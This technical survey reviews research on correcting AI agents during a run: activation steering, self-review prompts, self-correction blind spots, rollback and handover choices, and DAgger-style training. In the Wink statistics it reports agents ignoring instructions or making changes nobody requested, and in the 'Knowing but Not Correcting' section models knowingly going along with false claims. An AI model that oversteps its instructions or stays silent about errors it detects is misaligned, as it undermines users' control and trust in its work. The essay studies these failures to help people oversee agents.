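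In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues used a predictor to estimate from the model's activations, just before it gave its final answer, whether the solution would be wrong. They then either inserted text that prompted more reasoning or steered the model weakly towards more reasoning. They did this in every run or only in the 12.3% of runs that the predictor flagged. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

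| Intervention before the final answer | In every run | Only in flagged runs |
|---|---|---|
| Begin another numbered step | −1.59 | +0.91 |
| "Let me double-check this step by step." | −11.70 | +0.23 |
| "Wait, let me double check." | −30.50 | −0.68 |
| "Hmm, let me think about this more carefully." | −36.00 | −0.61 |
| Steer the last five layers | +0.45 | +0.76 |
| Steer the middle five layers | +0.38 | +0.76 |

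Weak steering did almost no harm even when applied in every run, while most of the inserted sentences did great damage unless the predictor limited when they were used. The inserted text that best matched the solution's format did the least harm. This fits the idea that unfamiliar text disrupts a model, but the other sentences may also have done more harm because they cast doubt on an answer that was usually right.

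Even the best text insertion spoiled 14 flagged runs that were heading for a right answer, while repairing 26 of the 90 that were heading for a wrong one. Roughly 56% of the about 162 flagged runs would have failed without it, which is above the break-even rate of about 40%, so the insertion produced a small net gain.

The predictor also has to suit the task. Its AUROC was 0.87 on solutions in the format it was trained on, but only 0.60 when the model could choose its own format for the same kind of problem. A developer who applied it to a coding agent without new training data might do little better than steering at random.

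### Returning activations to familiar regions

Another remedy still adds the steering vector but repairs the activation afterwards. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step, on a billion activations from ordinary text. To repair a steered activation, they mix it with an equal share of random noise, which the diffusion model then removes in about 20 steps. The result resembles the language model's normal activations and keeps much of the steered meaning.

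In one example, Luo and colleagues steered a model towards terms for scientific testing. Ordinary steering made it repeat "the determination of the method for" over and over, but with the repair it wrote a grammatical sentence about official testing methods. In tests of topics, character traits and positive sentiment, the repair made answers more fluent when the intended effect was equally strong.

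This result supports the familiar-region explanation more directly than the fitted curves do, because the repair makes activations more typical and the comparison holds the intended effect constant. But fluency is a weak standard for judging an agent. In one comparison, the repair allowed a steering strength of 3 instead of 2 at the same fluency, which was only 34 out of 100. The diffusion model also handles one token and one layer at a time, so it could make every activation look normal while the run as a whole strays from the task.

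Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, give a different explanation for the damage. They calculated how strongly small changes to the steering vector, in different directions, affect a model's next word. The model was extremely sensitive to changes in a few directions, and their effect varied erratically from one input to another. When the researchers steered with only the part of the vector that lay in those directions, the intended behaviour decreased on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the model, task and layer.

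The sensitive part makes up 1% to 5% of a typical vector's squared length. Removing it shortens the vector by less than 3% and barely changes its direction, yet the trimmed vector did better than the original in all 25 conditions in which the models wrote full answers. If the damage depended only on how far a push moves the activations, such a small trim should have made little difference. Both explanations may be partly right, since a short move in a sensitive direction may matter as much as a long move in a less sensitive one.

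Xu and colleagues instead trained the vector from the start to avoid damage. Their method, SPLIT, rewards a vector for increasing preference and penalises it for making both prepared answers less likely. SPLIT scored 1.65 out of 2 on both models on a combined measure of showing the concept, following instructions and writing fluently. The best existing method scored 1.56 on one model and 1.64 on the other.

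### Applying the same edit to runs that would have recovered

A run with an unusual activation partway through can still succeed. Huang proposes a test that takes this into account, though nobody has yet reported running it. The experimenter first lets a model answer many questions without steering, then selects the runs whose activations deviate from a reference by a set amount, whether they end with right or wrong answers. The experimenter then repeats all the selected runs, applying the same edit to each and keeping the prompt, evidence and method of choosing words unchanged.

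This gives the recovery and disruption rates for the deviating runs alone. To see why both rates matter, suppose that out of 100 deviating runs, 60 recover without help and 40 do not.

| | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers repaired | 10 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Right answers spoiled | 0 of 60 | 18 of 60 |
| Net gain | 10 | 10 |
| Net gain if 80 of 100 runs recovered without help | 5 | −10 |

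The two edits look equally good on the first model, but Edit B does more harm than good on a model that recovers more often, even though its two rates are the same on both models.

Huang also suggests varying where the edit is applied, because its effect can persist differently depending on whether it is made at the last token of the prompt, at each new token or throughout the prompt. Repeating the experiment with a random vector of the same length would show how much of the harm any disturbance of that size would cause. With a coding agent, the experimenter would also have to restore the files before each repeat.

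The test would fill a gap in the results of Sun and colleagues. Their figure of at least 97% covers every solution that was correct without steering, including those that never strayed far enough from the usual path to trigger it. The figure does not separate out the solutions that strayed but would have returned to that path without steering, which steering is most likely to spoil.

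## Asking the agent to check and correct itself

Steering requires access to a model's activations, but any user can ask an agent to check its own work. The developer watching the calendar agent could do this in three ways:

- *Review without evidence*: "Check whether your diagnosis is right."
- *Review with evidence*: "Check your diagnosis. The time-zone tests pass, but the saved dates are an hour off."
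- *Located repair*: "The save function drops the time zone. Fix that."

When the agent is told where the fault is, it only has to fix it. If it gets only a test result, it also has to find the fault. If it gets no evidence, it first has to judge whether there is a fault, usually with the same knowledge it used to do the work.

### When the request implies a fault

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested *intrinsic self-correction*, in which a model answers a question, reviews its answer without evidence and then answers again. The table shows the percentage of right answers on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

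| Model | Questions | Before review | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama-2 | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama-2 | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept 74.7% of its 1,319 answers through both reviews. Among the rest, about 16 more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. On CommonSenseQA, the drop in accuracy after one review means GPT-3.5 gave up at least 460 right answers, about half of those it had.

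In *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science questions, five non-thinking models made 342 answers worse and 233 better when they reviewed their work. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had identified a problem that did not exist. Reviews lowered accuracy by 2.6% on easy questions and by 1.1% on hard ones, where fewer answers were right to begin with.

The wording of the request probably caused some of these false alarms. GPT-3.5 had been told to "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", which presupposes that there are problems. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that was asked where to find a snake in tall grass and correctly chose "field". When asked to find problems with that answer, it noted that snakes also live in forests and changed its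 answer to "tropical forest". When asked instead to verify whether the answer was the most appropriate one, it kept "field".

With neutral wording, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA went from 75.9% to 76.0%. Liu and colleagues also set the temperature to 0, while Huang and colleagues had set it to 1 for this model, so wording may not explain the whole difference between their results. Llama-2's accuracy on the same kind of question fell from 64% to 24% even after a neutral request, "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation."

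People seldom ask for a second look at an answer they are happy with. A model that learned from human conversations could therefore reasonably treat even a neutral request to check its work as a sign of error, much as an agent might trust a critic's false alarm.

### Reviews by newer models

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, repeated the test with five newer models and found that reviews without evidence now help more often than they hurt. The next table gives some of their results, with the changes converted into percentages of the first answers that were right and of those that were wrong. SAT is a logic puzzle in which the model must make a long formula true, BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE is a set of expert-level questions.

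| Model | Task | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | SAT | 0% | 74% | 75.6% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | BBEH, multiple choice | 38% | 20% | 35.0% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | BBEH, multiple choice | 3% | 25% | 84.0% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | HLE, multiple choice | 27% | 16% | 34.2% | 35.4% |

SAT solutions are hard to find but easy to check, since the model only has to put the proposed values into the formula. Reviews also helped more on BBEH tasks whose answers were easier to check (a correlation of 0.65), and did little or nothing for tasks such as recommending a film. In the word game Codenames, where a clue is neither right nor wrong, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

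The two Gemini models, which reason before they answer, gained only a little. Stav and colleagues suggest that such models already correct themselves while reasoning, which leaves fewer errors for a review to find. On HLE, Gemini 2.5 Pro still changed more than a quarter of its right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy rose only because two thirds of its first answers were wrong.

A review also takes extra computation, which an overseer could use for fresh attempts instead. When Huang and colleagues took the majority answer from three separate attempts, the accuracy of an early version of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K rose from 76.7% to 82.5%. Stav and colleagues did not make this comparison, so it is unclear whether their reviews would do better than a majority vote.

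### The same error in the user's text and the model's own

A model may fail to correct its answer because it lacks the knowledge, or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. To separate these explanations, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors in two places. In one version, the user asked for 1 + 1 and added that the answer was 3. In the other, the user asked only the question, and the experimenter started the model's reply with "The answer is 3." The model then continued. Other errors were in longer mathematical solutions. The measure is

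blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply / accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the error is in the user's message and 28% when it is in the model's own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average over 14 open-weight models without thinking was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%. Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some did slightly better with errors in their own replies.

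Tsui attributes the difference to training examples. In the ordinary conversation datasets, the median example contained no words that might begin a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median examples contained 30 and 170 such words. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training, so most of these models had the knowledge to correct the planted errors.

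But these results don't apply directly to a review request. In the experiment, the model starts a new reply when the error is in the user's message, but is already partway through a reply when the error is in its own text. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of starting a new reply from the effect of whose text contains the error. A review request also makes the model start a new reply, which may remove part of the blind spot.

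Real mistakes are also harder for models to catch than planted ones. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having a model review its work in a new session, where the work looks like someone else's, but it does not measure the blind spot directly. Tsui's figures suggest that changing only the apparent author would expose few of an agent's real mistakes.

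Other evidence suggests the blind spot is not a fixed limit of models without thinking. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning and found some self-correction in every model tested. On one set of competition problems, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B recovered about as well as a reasoning model. An error in the middle of a solution may be easier to correct than one in a finished answer, because the model still has steps to write.

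### What outside evidence adds

Huang and colleagues also ran reviews in which they used the answer key to stop as soon as an answer was right. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7% in these reviews, whereas ordinary reviews had roughly halved it. Using the answer key prevented the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one. It may also have helped by elimination, since a model choosing again among five options will sometimes pick the right one by luck.

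An overseer rarely has an answer key, but a good test can partly substitute for one. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey, concludes that self-correction can work when reliable outside feedback is available. That feedback must also cover the part of the work in question. If the calendar tests check only the time-zone function, passing them doesn't show whether the program stores dates correctly.

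Naming the fault can help further, but in the RIPPLE experiments coding agents did worse with a wrong diagnosis than with no critique. A developer who is sure that the save function is at fault should therefore say so, but one who is only guessing is safer giving the agent the failed test and letting it find the cause.

Agents that use tools get some outside evidence from every action. In one web task described by Duan and colleagues, an agent looking for flights typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed on the next step and was back on the airline's site three steps later. When agents visibly noticed an error and went on to repair it, they typically noticed it within about one step. On desktop tasks, they completed 73% of those repairs within two further steps.

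These agents recovered from 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on websites, but the website tests used a different model and set-up. After recovering from one error, they recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of other types. They may have reused what they learned, or some types of error may be easier to fix. Nobody asked these agents to review anything, so the figures measure how often they recover unprompted, not how much asking would help.

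Little evidence exists on how the newest agents respond to requests to review their work. In the PersonaCodeBench session, GPT-6.1 Sol reran its tests after needless requests for evidence and did not change its repair. This is a single case, but it shows an advantage of coding agents, which can run the program, over chat models without tools, which can only reread their answers. The developer can ask the agent to run a specific check, and "Save a meeting for 9:00 and show me the stored date" is a more useful request than "Are you sure?"

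### Continuing a task despite a false claim

Sometimes the user's instructions contain a mistake that the agent knows enough to correct, but it carries on without doing so. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 false claims. One was that Einstein received the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity, when he received it mainly for explaining the photoelectric effect. The models saw each claim both alone and in a task that included some background, a required format and an instruction discouraging extra comments.

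The eight models corrected between 80% and 99% of the claims when shown the claims alone, but far fewer when the claims appeared within a task. GPT-5.1 went from 96.3% to 10.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 99.0% to 68.3%, and Qwen3.5-Plus from 98.7% to 79.7%. Each claim had up to ten task versions, and it took a median of one to four attempts, depending on the model, to find one in which the model went along with the error. The within-task results may therefore overstate how often a model would fail to correct a claim in a single request.

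Chen and colleagues argue that the models still detect the error. In Qwen3.5-9B, the false words were about equally surprising to the model with and without the task, and its activations at those words were nearly identical. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because words can surprise a model for reasons other than being false. Better evidence is that the same model had corrected the same claim when the claim was presented on its own. The models were also told not to add extra comments, so a model that stayed silent was partly following instructions.

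A general instruction to check facts did not solve the problem. It led Qwen3.5-9B to correct 20.5% of 134 claims that the model had let pass, and it did not help Llama 3.1 8B. Steering Qwen3.5-9B towards correction raised the share to 58.2%, but its accuracy on a general test of knowledge and reasoning fell from 77.6% to 61.0%.

These errors were in the user's text, yet the models in the blind-spot experiment had readily corrected errors there. The difference seems to be whether the request leaves room for a correction. Suppose the developer tells the calendar agent that the program stores dates in London time, but the code the agent has read uses New York time. The agent may write the London conversion anyway. If the developer asks separately, before the work continues, whether the code really uses London time, the request is closer to those in which models usually corrected the false claim.

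### When a review lowers accuracy

If 80 of 100 answers are right, a review makes some share of those 80 wrong and corrects some share of the other 20. The rates in the first four rows are invented, and those in the last row are Gemini 2.5 Pro's on HLE.

| Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Change from right to wrong | Change from wrong to right | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
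| 0% | 40% | 0 | 8 | 88 |
| 5% | 40% | 4 | 8 | 84 |
| 10% | 40% | 8 | 8 | 80 |
| 20% | 40% | 16 | 8 | 72 |
| 27% | 16% | 22 | 3 | 61 |

By the break-even formula, a review lowers accuracy in this example if the share of right answers it makes wrong is more than a quarter of the share of wrong answers it corrects. If 95 of the 100 answers had been right at the start, the limit would be one nineteenth instead of a quarter. A review that corrected 40% of the wrong answers would then lower accuracy if it made more than about 2% of the right ones wrong.

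Evidence changes the result by limiting which answers the agent reviews. Suppose the developer asks for a review only when a test fails, and the test fails for 15 of the 20 wrong answers and, mistakenly, 5 of the 80 right ones. At the rates in the fourth row, the agent fixes 6 wrong answers and spoils 1 right one, so 85 are right instead of the 72 that would be right if it reviewed all 100.

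## Rolling back, clearing the history or starting again

Even if the calendar agent accepts that its diagnosis was wrong, its edits to the time-zone function remain in the project, and the steps where it argued for them remain in its history. The developer has to decide how much of this to keep.

| Choice | What the agent keeps | What it loses | Emails and other outside actions |
|---|---|---|---|
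| Continue with a message | The whole history, including the errors | Nothing | Remain, and the history records them |
| Undo steps | History and files up to the chosen point | All later work, including the sound parts | Remain, but the history may not record them |
| Remove errors from the history | The rest of the history and all files | Any useful facts in the deleted text | Remain, but the history may not record them |
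| Hand a summary to a fresh run | The files and whatever the summary contains | Everything the summary leaves out | Remain, and the new run may repeat them |
| Restart with a better instruction | The new instruction | The whole investigation | Remain, and the new run may repeat them |

None of these choices takes back an email.

Claude Code offers most of these options in one menu. Anthropic explains that a user can return to an earlier prompt and restore the files, the conversation or both, or summarize part of the conversation. Restoring only the files or only the conversation means the two no longer match. Restoring files reverses only changes made with Claude Code's own editing tools. It misses changes the agent made through shell commands, most edits by helper agents, and usually edits made outside the session. Anthropic therefore tells users to keep using version control such as Git.

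### Continuing with a message

The largest record of this choice comes from Wink, the system at Meta that inserts guidance into running coding sessions. Nanda and colleagues had a language model search almost 43,000 runs for three kinds of misbehaviour, and it found at least one in 29.2% of them:

- *Specification drift*: the agent did not follow instructions (16.0% of runs) or made changes that nobody had requested (6.6%).
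- *Reasoning problems*: the agent repeated the same actions without progress (5.2%).
- *Tool call failures*: the agent kept using a tool wrongly (14.0%).

The recovery rate was 91% after a single intervention but 79% in the 5,360 runs with several. The gap was largest for reasoning problems (94% versus 74%) and smallest for tool call failures (92% versus 88%). Runs that need several interventions are probably harder, so the gap does not show that later messages do harm. But an agent that keeps looping after one message may need something other than a second message.

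These rates also depend on how accurately the model judged recovery. The researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand and found that about 86% of the runs it had marked as recovered really had. If that share holds throughout, about 78% of the single-intervention runs truly recovered, plus any recoveries the model missed.

Every run behind these rates received guidance, but a live test at Meta included a comparison group, with half of the traffic running without Wink for 15 days. With Wink, 5.07% of tool calls failed, compared with 5.29% without it. Sessions also used 5.3% fewer tokens, and engineers intervened 4.2% less often. These averages include many sessions in which Wink never intervened, so the effect on sessions in which it did may be larger. The test didn't measure whether the finished code worked, so it can't show how many runs were going well until the guidance made them worse.

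Some failures cannot be fixed by any message to the agent. In 19% of the failed recoveries that Nanda and colleagues read, the editor or a tool had broken down.

### Undoing steps and trimming the history

When a developer undoes steps, the same model chooses again from the same earlier history with the same probabilities, so without new information only chance will lead it to a different action. Undoing steps can also delete the evidence that justified undoing them. If a test failed at step 11 and the developer returns to step 8, the agent no longer has the test result unless the developer adds it to the next message.

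Removing errors from the history can keep more of the useful work. Sinha and colleagues tried a simple version of this on their running-sum task, where a model's past mistakes make new ones more likely. They let Gemma 3 12B see only its most recent turns. The fewer turns it saw, the longer it stayed accurate.

The task suits this method unusually well because the model needs only the dictionary of numbers and its latest total to answer the next turn. Sinha and colleagues point out that a fixed window works only when later steps don't depend on steps from much earlier. If the calendar agent saw only its last five steps, it would lose some of its bad reasoning, but it would also lose the script that reproduces the bug and perhaps an early instruction not to email anyone.

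A window removes the oldest text, whether or not it contains the errors the developer wants to remove. Removing the errors requires knowing which steps were wrong and which later conclusions relied on them. Trimming also leaves the most recent error in place. If the latest total is wrong, the model adds the next number to it, however short the history is.

### Handing the work to a fresh run

A fresh run has no history, so it has to find out what the old run did. In *ContinuityBench*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, researchers interrupted GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash at set points in three existing sets of agent tasks. They resumed each task from its current state with no earlier context, with a structured summary, or with the summary and the full list of past actions. Average success fell from 41.7% without interruption to 28.0%. The interruptions came whether or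 not the agent had made a mistake, so clearing the history of a run that is going well could make it more likely to fail.

The summary alone did better than the summary with all past actions in 11 of 18 combinations of task set, model and kind of interruption. If the two were equally good, the summary alone would do better in at least 11 of 18 by chance about 24% of the time. This is weak evidence for leaving the actions out, but it counts against assuming that more context is always better.

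In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) found that the full record helped most. They interrupted a Qwen coding agent at 181 points in 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and had three models take over from the same files. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the typical length of the first prompt.

| Handover | Qwen takes over | Gemma takes over | Devstral takes over | Characters in first prompt |
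|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4% | 42.5% | 34.3% | 7,200 |
| Full record | 52.5% | 49.2% | 49.2% | 87,000 |
| Free-form summary | 51.4% | 44.2% | 43.6% | 9,800 |
| Structured notes | 50.8% | 43.6% | 44.8% | 10,000 |

The gains from summaries and notes were statistically clear only for Devstral, but the savings in effort were more consistent. The median number of actions and tool results was 57–59% lower with the full record, and 20–46% lower with a summary or notes, than with the files alone. Agents with only the files had to work out again what the first agent had changed, tested and seen fail.

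Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) reports the opposite pattern. Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, took command-line tasks that the weak model GPT-4o mini had failed and had stronger models continue from where it left off. The stronger models did best when given only the files and the rest of the working environment, worse when also given a summary of the failed actions, and worst when given the full record. Their average score was 11.2% on recovery, compared with 26.3% when they started tasks afresh. Some of that drop may be because tasks that GPT-4o mini fails are probably harder than average. The ranking of models also changed. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from first on fresh tasks to third on recovery, while GPT-5 came first on recovery despite scoring only 20.2% on fresh tasks.

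The quality of the inherited work could explain the disagreement. Letta kept only runs that had failed. KC and Budathoki interrupted runs whether or not they were going well, and at 61 of the 181 points where they interrupted, the first agent had already solved the task. They also told the new agent to treat the handover as evidence and check it. An overseer who steps in because a run has gone badly wrong is in a situation closer to Letta's.

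Even so, a record of failure can be useful. KC and Budathoki saw some of the largest gains from earlier context just after the first agent had failed a test and tried to respond. Including it at that point raised success by up to 12.9 percentage points for Qwen and 19.4 for Devstral. A good handover might therefore keep test results and discard the arguments for the failed approach, although none of these experiments tested that combination.

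The effect of a handover also depends on the model that receives it. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, gave six models 1,039 takeover tasks. A structured record helped all six find the relevant evidence in a project and helped most, but not all, continue the work. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) found that switching models for the last turn of a conversation could change the success rate on an instruction-following test by −8 to +13 percentage points. Switching models during a handover may therefore help or harm the run for reasons unrelated to the correction.

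### Restating the whole task in one prompt

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a user reveals a task piece by piece. In one of their problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. If the user mentions the melting last, a model may already have answered three hours. The right answer is five hours, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

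Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces. The models tended to fill gaps with assumptions, answer too early and then rely on those answers. *ICLR 2026 Outstanding Paper*, a summary by the blogger finisky, reports that the models performed about 95% as well as with the original instruction when the same pieces arrived together as a list in one prompt, so the loss did not come from the rewording.

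Laban and colleagues also let the conversation finish and then restated every requirement in one last message. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) notes that this helped but did not restore the original performance. The last message had the same requirements as the single prompt, and the model had already had several chances to answer. The main difference was the conversation before it, which suggests that clearing the history helps even when the instruction stays the same. The earlier conversation also gave the model more text to read, so the errors in it may not explain the whole difference.

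Later work reproduced the drop. *Found in Conversation* (2026) measured a loss of at least 31% in the models it tested. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL with Verifiable Accuracy* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now old models, kept only about 60% of their single-prompt performance. The evidence on restating is more mixed. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* reports that when models answered from documents found by a search program, repeating earlier messages could recover most or all of the loss without clearing any history. But the repeated text also had to work as a search query, and with one search method the final restatement found documents that were less useful than those found with the user's last short message.

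In the snowball problem, a fresh start loses nothing because the user's messages contain everything the chat model needs. But a coding agent that starts again can lose what it has learned about the project, which the user may not know.

Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code nonetheless recommends starting again early: "After two failed corrections, /clear and write a better initial prompt". The command clears the conversation, and the new prompt should include what the user has learned. The guide says this "almost always" beats a long session full of corrections. The advice comes from practice, and Anthropic gives no experiment or figures for it. Following it also changes both the history and the instruction. Restarts with nothing carried over barely helped in Wang and colleagues' experiment, so the better instruction may account for much of the benefit.

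### Actions that a new run might repeat

A new run can do further damage if it has no record of what the old one did outside the conversation. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice and send the receipt. A second model takes over after the first has paid the invoice but before it has sent the receipt. The second model might start again and pay the invoice twice, or it might find the payment and report the task finished without sending the receipt.

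Their system handles the takeover in three stages:

1. Before the new model proposes anything, the system lists what is already settled, such as the payment, and what remains to be done.
2. The new model submits a plan for all the remaining work. The system rejects the plan if it repeats the payment or leaves out the receipt.
3. The system carries out the plan and counts a step as done only when the live service confirms it.

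Checking the whole plan matters because a program that checks one action at a time can block a second payment but can't detect that the plan leaves out sending the receipt. Deng and colleagues designed the system to save money by passing work from a cheap model to a stronger one. It solved an average of 70.8% of tasks across five sets, at about 35% of the cost of using the stronger model for everything, which solved 69.6%.

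The list can still be incomplete. An audit found that the system had accounted for 62 of 68 required lasting changes, and a later stage cannot restore an item that the list omits. The system also preserves earlier choices without checking whether they were right. If the calendar agent has emailed wrong meeting times, an overseer has to add "send a correction" to the list.

### The calendar agent after two failed corrections

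Suppose the calendar agent has reached step 20. It has rewritten the time-zone function and emailed wrong meeting times to 12 of 40 participants. The developer now knows that the original function passed its tests and that the program saves dates an hour off. The developer first stops the agent, blocks its access to email and writes down who received a message. The choices then come in this order:

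1. **Continue with a message.** The developer reports both findings and asks the agent to restore the function and examine how the program saves dates. This keeps the script that reproduces the bug and the record of the emails. If the agent turns to the saving code, the developer lets it work.
2. **Undo steps.** If the agent goes back to the time-zone function even after a second message, Anthropic's advice is to clear the session. The developer could instead return the files and conversation to the point just before the diagnosis. The next message must repeat the findings about the dates and mention the 12 emails, because the undone steps contained both. The developer also uses Git to look for changes made through shell commands.
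3. **Remove errors from the history.** This is better than undoing if the later steps produced something useful, such as a list of every place where the program reads a stored date. The developer condenses those steps into a summary that keeps the list, the test results and the emails, but not the case against the time-zone function. The developer still has to restore that function, since a summary changes no files.
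4. **Hand a summary to a fresh run.** If the old diagnosis keeps coming back, the developer restores the original function and gives a new agent a short note. It says where to find the script, what the tests showed, that the cause is still unconfirmed, and that 12 people have the wrong times. It also sets a check for the repair: a meeting saved for 9:00 must still be at 9:00 when the program reads it back.
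5. **Restart with a better instruction.** If the script or the notes themselves look unreliable, the developer restores the whole project and writes one complete request, including the 9:00 check. The new agent has to investigate from the beginning, and it still needs to know about the emails if its task includes contacting participants.

Once the repair passes the check, the developer sends the 12 participants the right times.

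## Training agents to withstand correction

A correction during a run doesn't change the model's parameters, so the calendar agent may blame the time-zone function again next week, and the same remark from the developer may throw it off again. People who train models can use corrections as training data. An agent may then learn to recover from its own mistakes, so that it needs correcting less often, or it may learn to judge and use corrections. Nearly all the experiments measure how well the trained agent works alone, so they show much more about recovering from mistakes than about handling corrections.

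### Labelling the situations the learner reaches

Behaviour cloning uses only the situations an expert reached, which is why its loss can grow with the square of the task's length. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, adds the situations that the learner gets into by itself. Ross and colleagues give these steps:

1. Let the expert do the task several times. Record every situation and the expert's action in it, and train a first policy on these records.
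2. Run the task again with control shared. At each step the expert acts with probability β, and the policy acts otherwise.
3. In every situation that comes up, record what the expert would do, whoever is acting.
4. Add these records to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Lower β and repeat from step 2. After the last round, keep the policy that does best in validation.

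In round i, the mixture of the expert π* and the current policy π̂_i is

π_i = β_i π* + (1 − β_i) π̂_i

β is 1 in the first round. If it halves each time, the expert takes half of the steps in round 2 and an eighth in round 4. The theory requires only that the average of β over all rounds approaches zero. Ross and colleagues often got the best results by dropping β to zero straight after the first round, so that the expert never acted again.

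With DAgger, therefore, most of the correction goes into the training data and little reaches the agent during the run. Suppose a programmer uses it on the calendar agent. At step 11, as the agent starts rewriting the wrong function, the programmer notes that it should look at how the program saves dates. The agent never sees the note and keeps rewriting. At step 12, the programmer notes that it should now restore the half-rewritten function. The next policy is trained on both notes. The second note is more unusual, because an expert working alone would never have started the rewrite.

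The guarantee again depends on u, the most that one wrong action can cost. After a number of rounds on the order of uT, ignoring logarithms, at least one of the trained policies satisfies

loss of policy ≤ loss of expert + u · T · ε_N + a constant

Here ε_N is the average error, over all the situations collected in N rounds, of the single policy that fits them best in hindsight. Each round tests the current policy on the situations it gets itself into, and DAgger then picks the policy that would have done best on all the situations collected so far. Over many rounds, the average error of the policies picked this way approaches that of the best fixed policy, a property called *no regret*. At least one of them must then do nearly as well as the best fixed policy on the situations that its own behaviour produced, which are the ones it will meet when it acts alone.

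The proof assumes that the loss curves upward around a single lowest point, which isn't true of large neural networks. It also assumes unlimited runs in each round. With only a few runs per round, the number of rounds needed rises to the order of u²T². If the learner cannot imitate the expert in all these situations, ε_N is large and the bound doesn't help much.

### When a person takes over and hands back

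People find it hard to label steps they do not control. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that a driver steers partly by feeling how the car responds, and loses that feedback when a half-trained policy is steering. If control switches at random, the car seems to respond late and the driver may overcorrect. Switching between two controllers can even make a system unstable when each controller is stable on its own, so correcting a policy can itself cause problems.

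In HG-DAgger, a person watches the policy drive, takes over when they see danger, brings the car back to safety and returns control. The program records the person's actions only during these takeovers. Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary cars. They trained a first policy on 10,000 expert actions and added up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or behaviour cloning, judged by how often the car left the road or hit something. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the policy was driving more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the human labels got worse as the person had less control over the car.

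The drawback of this method is that nobody records what an expert would do while the policy is driving, including in the seconds before a takeover, when the policy makes its mistake. The next policy gets examples of steering back from the edge of the road, but only the original demonstrations show how to avoid drifting there. The data also contain no corrections for driving that is clumsy but safe, or for mistakes the person overlooks. Kelly and colleagues warn against using the method where people cannot quickly recognise and react to danger. This is often the case with code. If the developer takes over the calendar agent at step 12, the takeover provides no label for the step where the agent first settled on the wrong function, a choice that may have looked reasonable at the time.

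A person's corrections can also rest on information the agent lacks. Zeng and colleagues used a variant of HG-DAgger on a simulated robot that attaches a leg to a table. For each failed run, they chose a moment to intervene, reset the simulation to that point and recorded an expert continuing from there. After three rounds of 40 corrections, the robots made fewer basic errors, such as missing the hole. But one set of robots, trained on an expert whose actions depended on more history than the robots could see, still repeatedly lined up the leg without inserting it. The corrections came from the same expert, so they left the same ambiguity about what to do next and may have reinforced it. A trainer who has the calendar agent copy a developer's takeovers should therefore also record the facts the developer was acting on.

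### An early attempt without an expert

Samy Bengio and colleagues at Google proposed scheduled sampling in 2015 to get some of DAgger's benefit without querying an expert. During training, a language model sometimes receives its own previous word as input instead of the correct one, and this happens more often as training goes on. The word it has to predict still comes from the original text.

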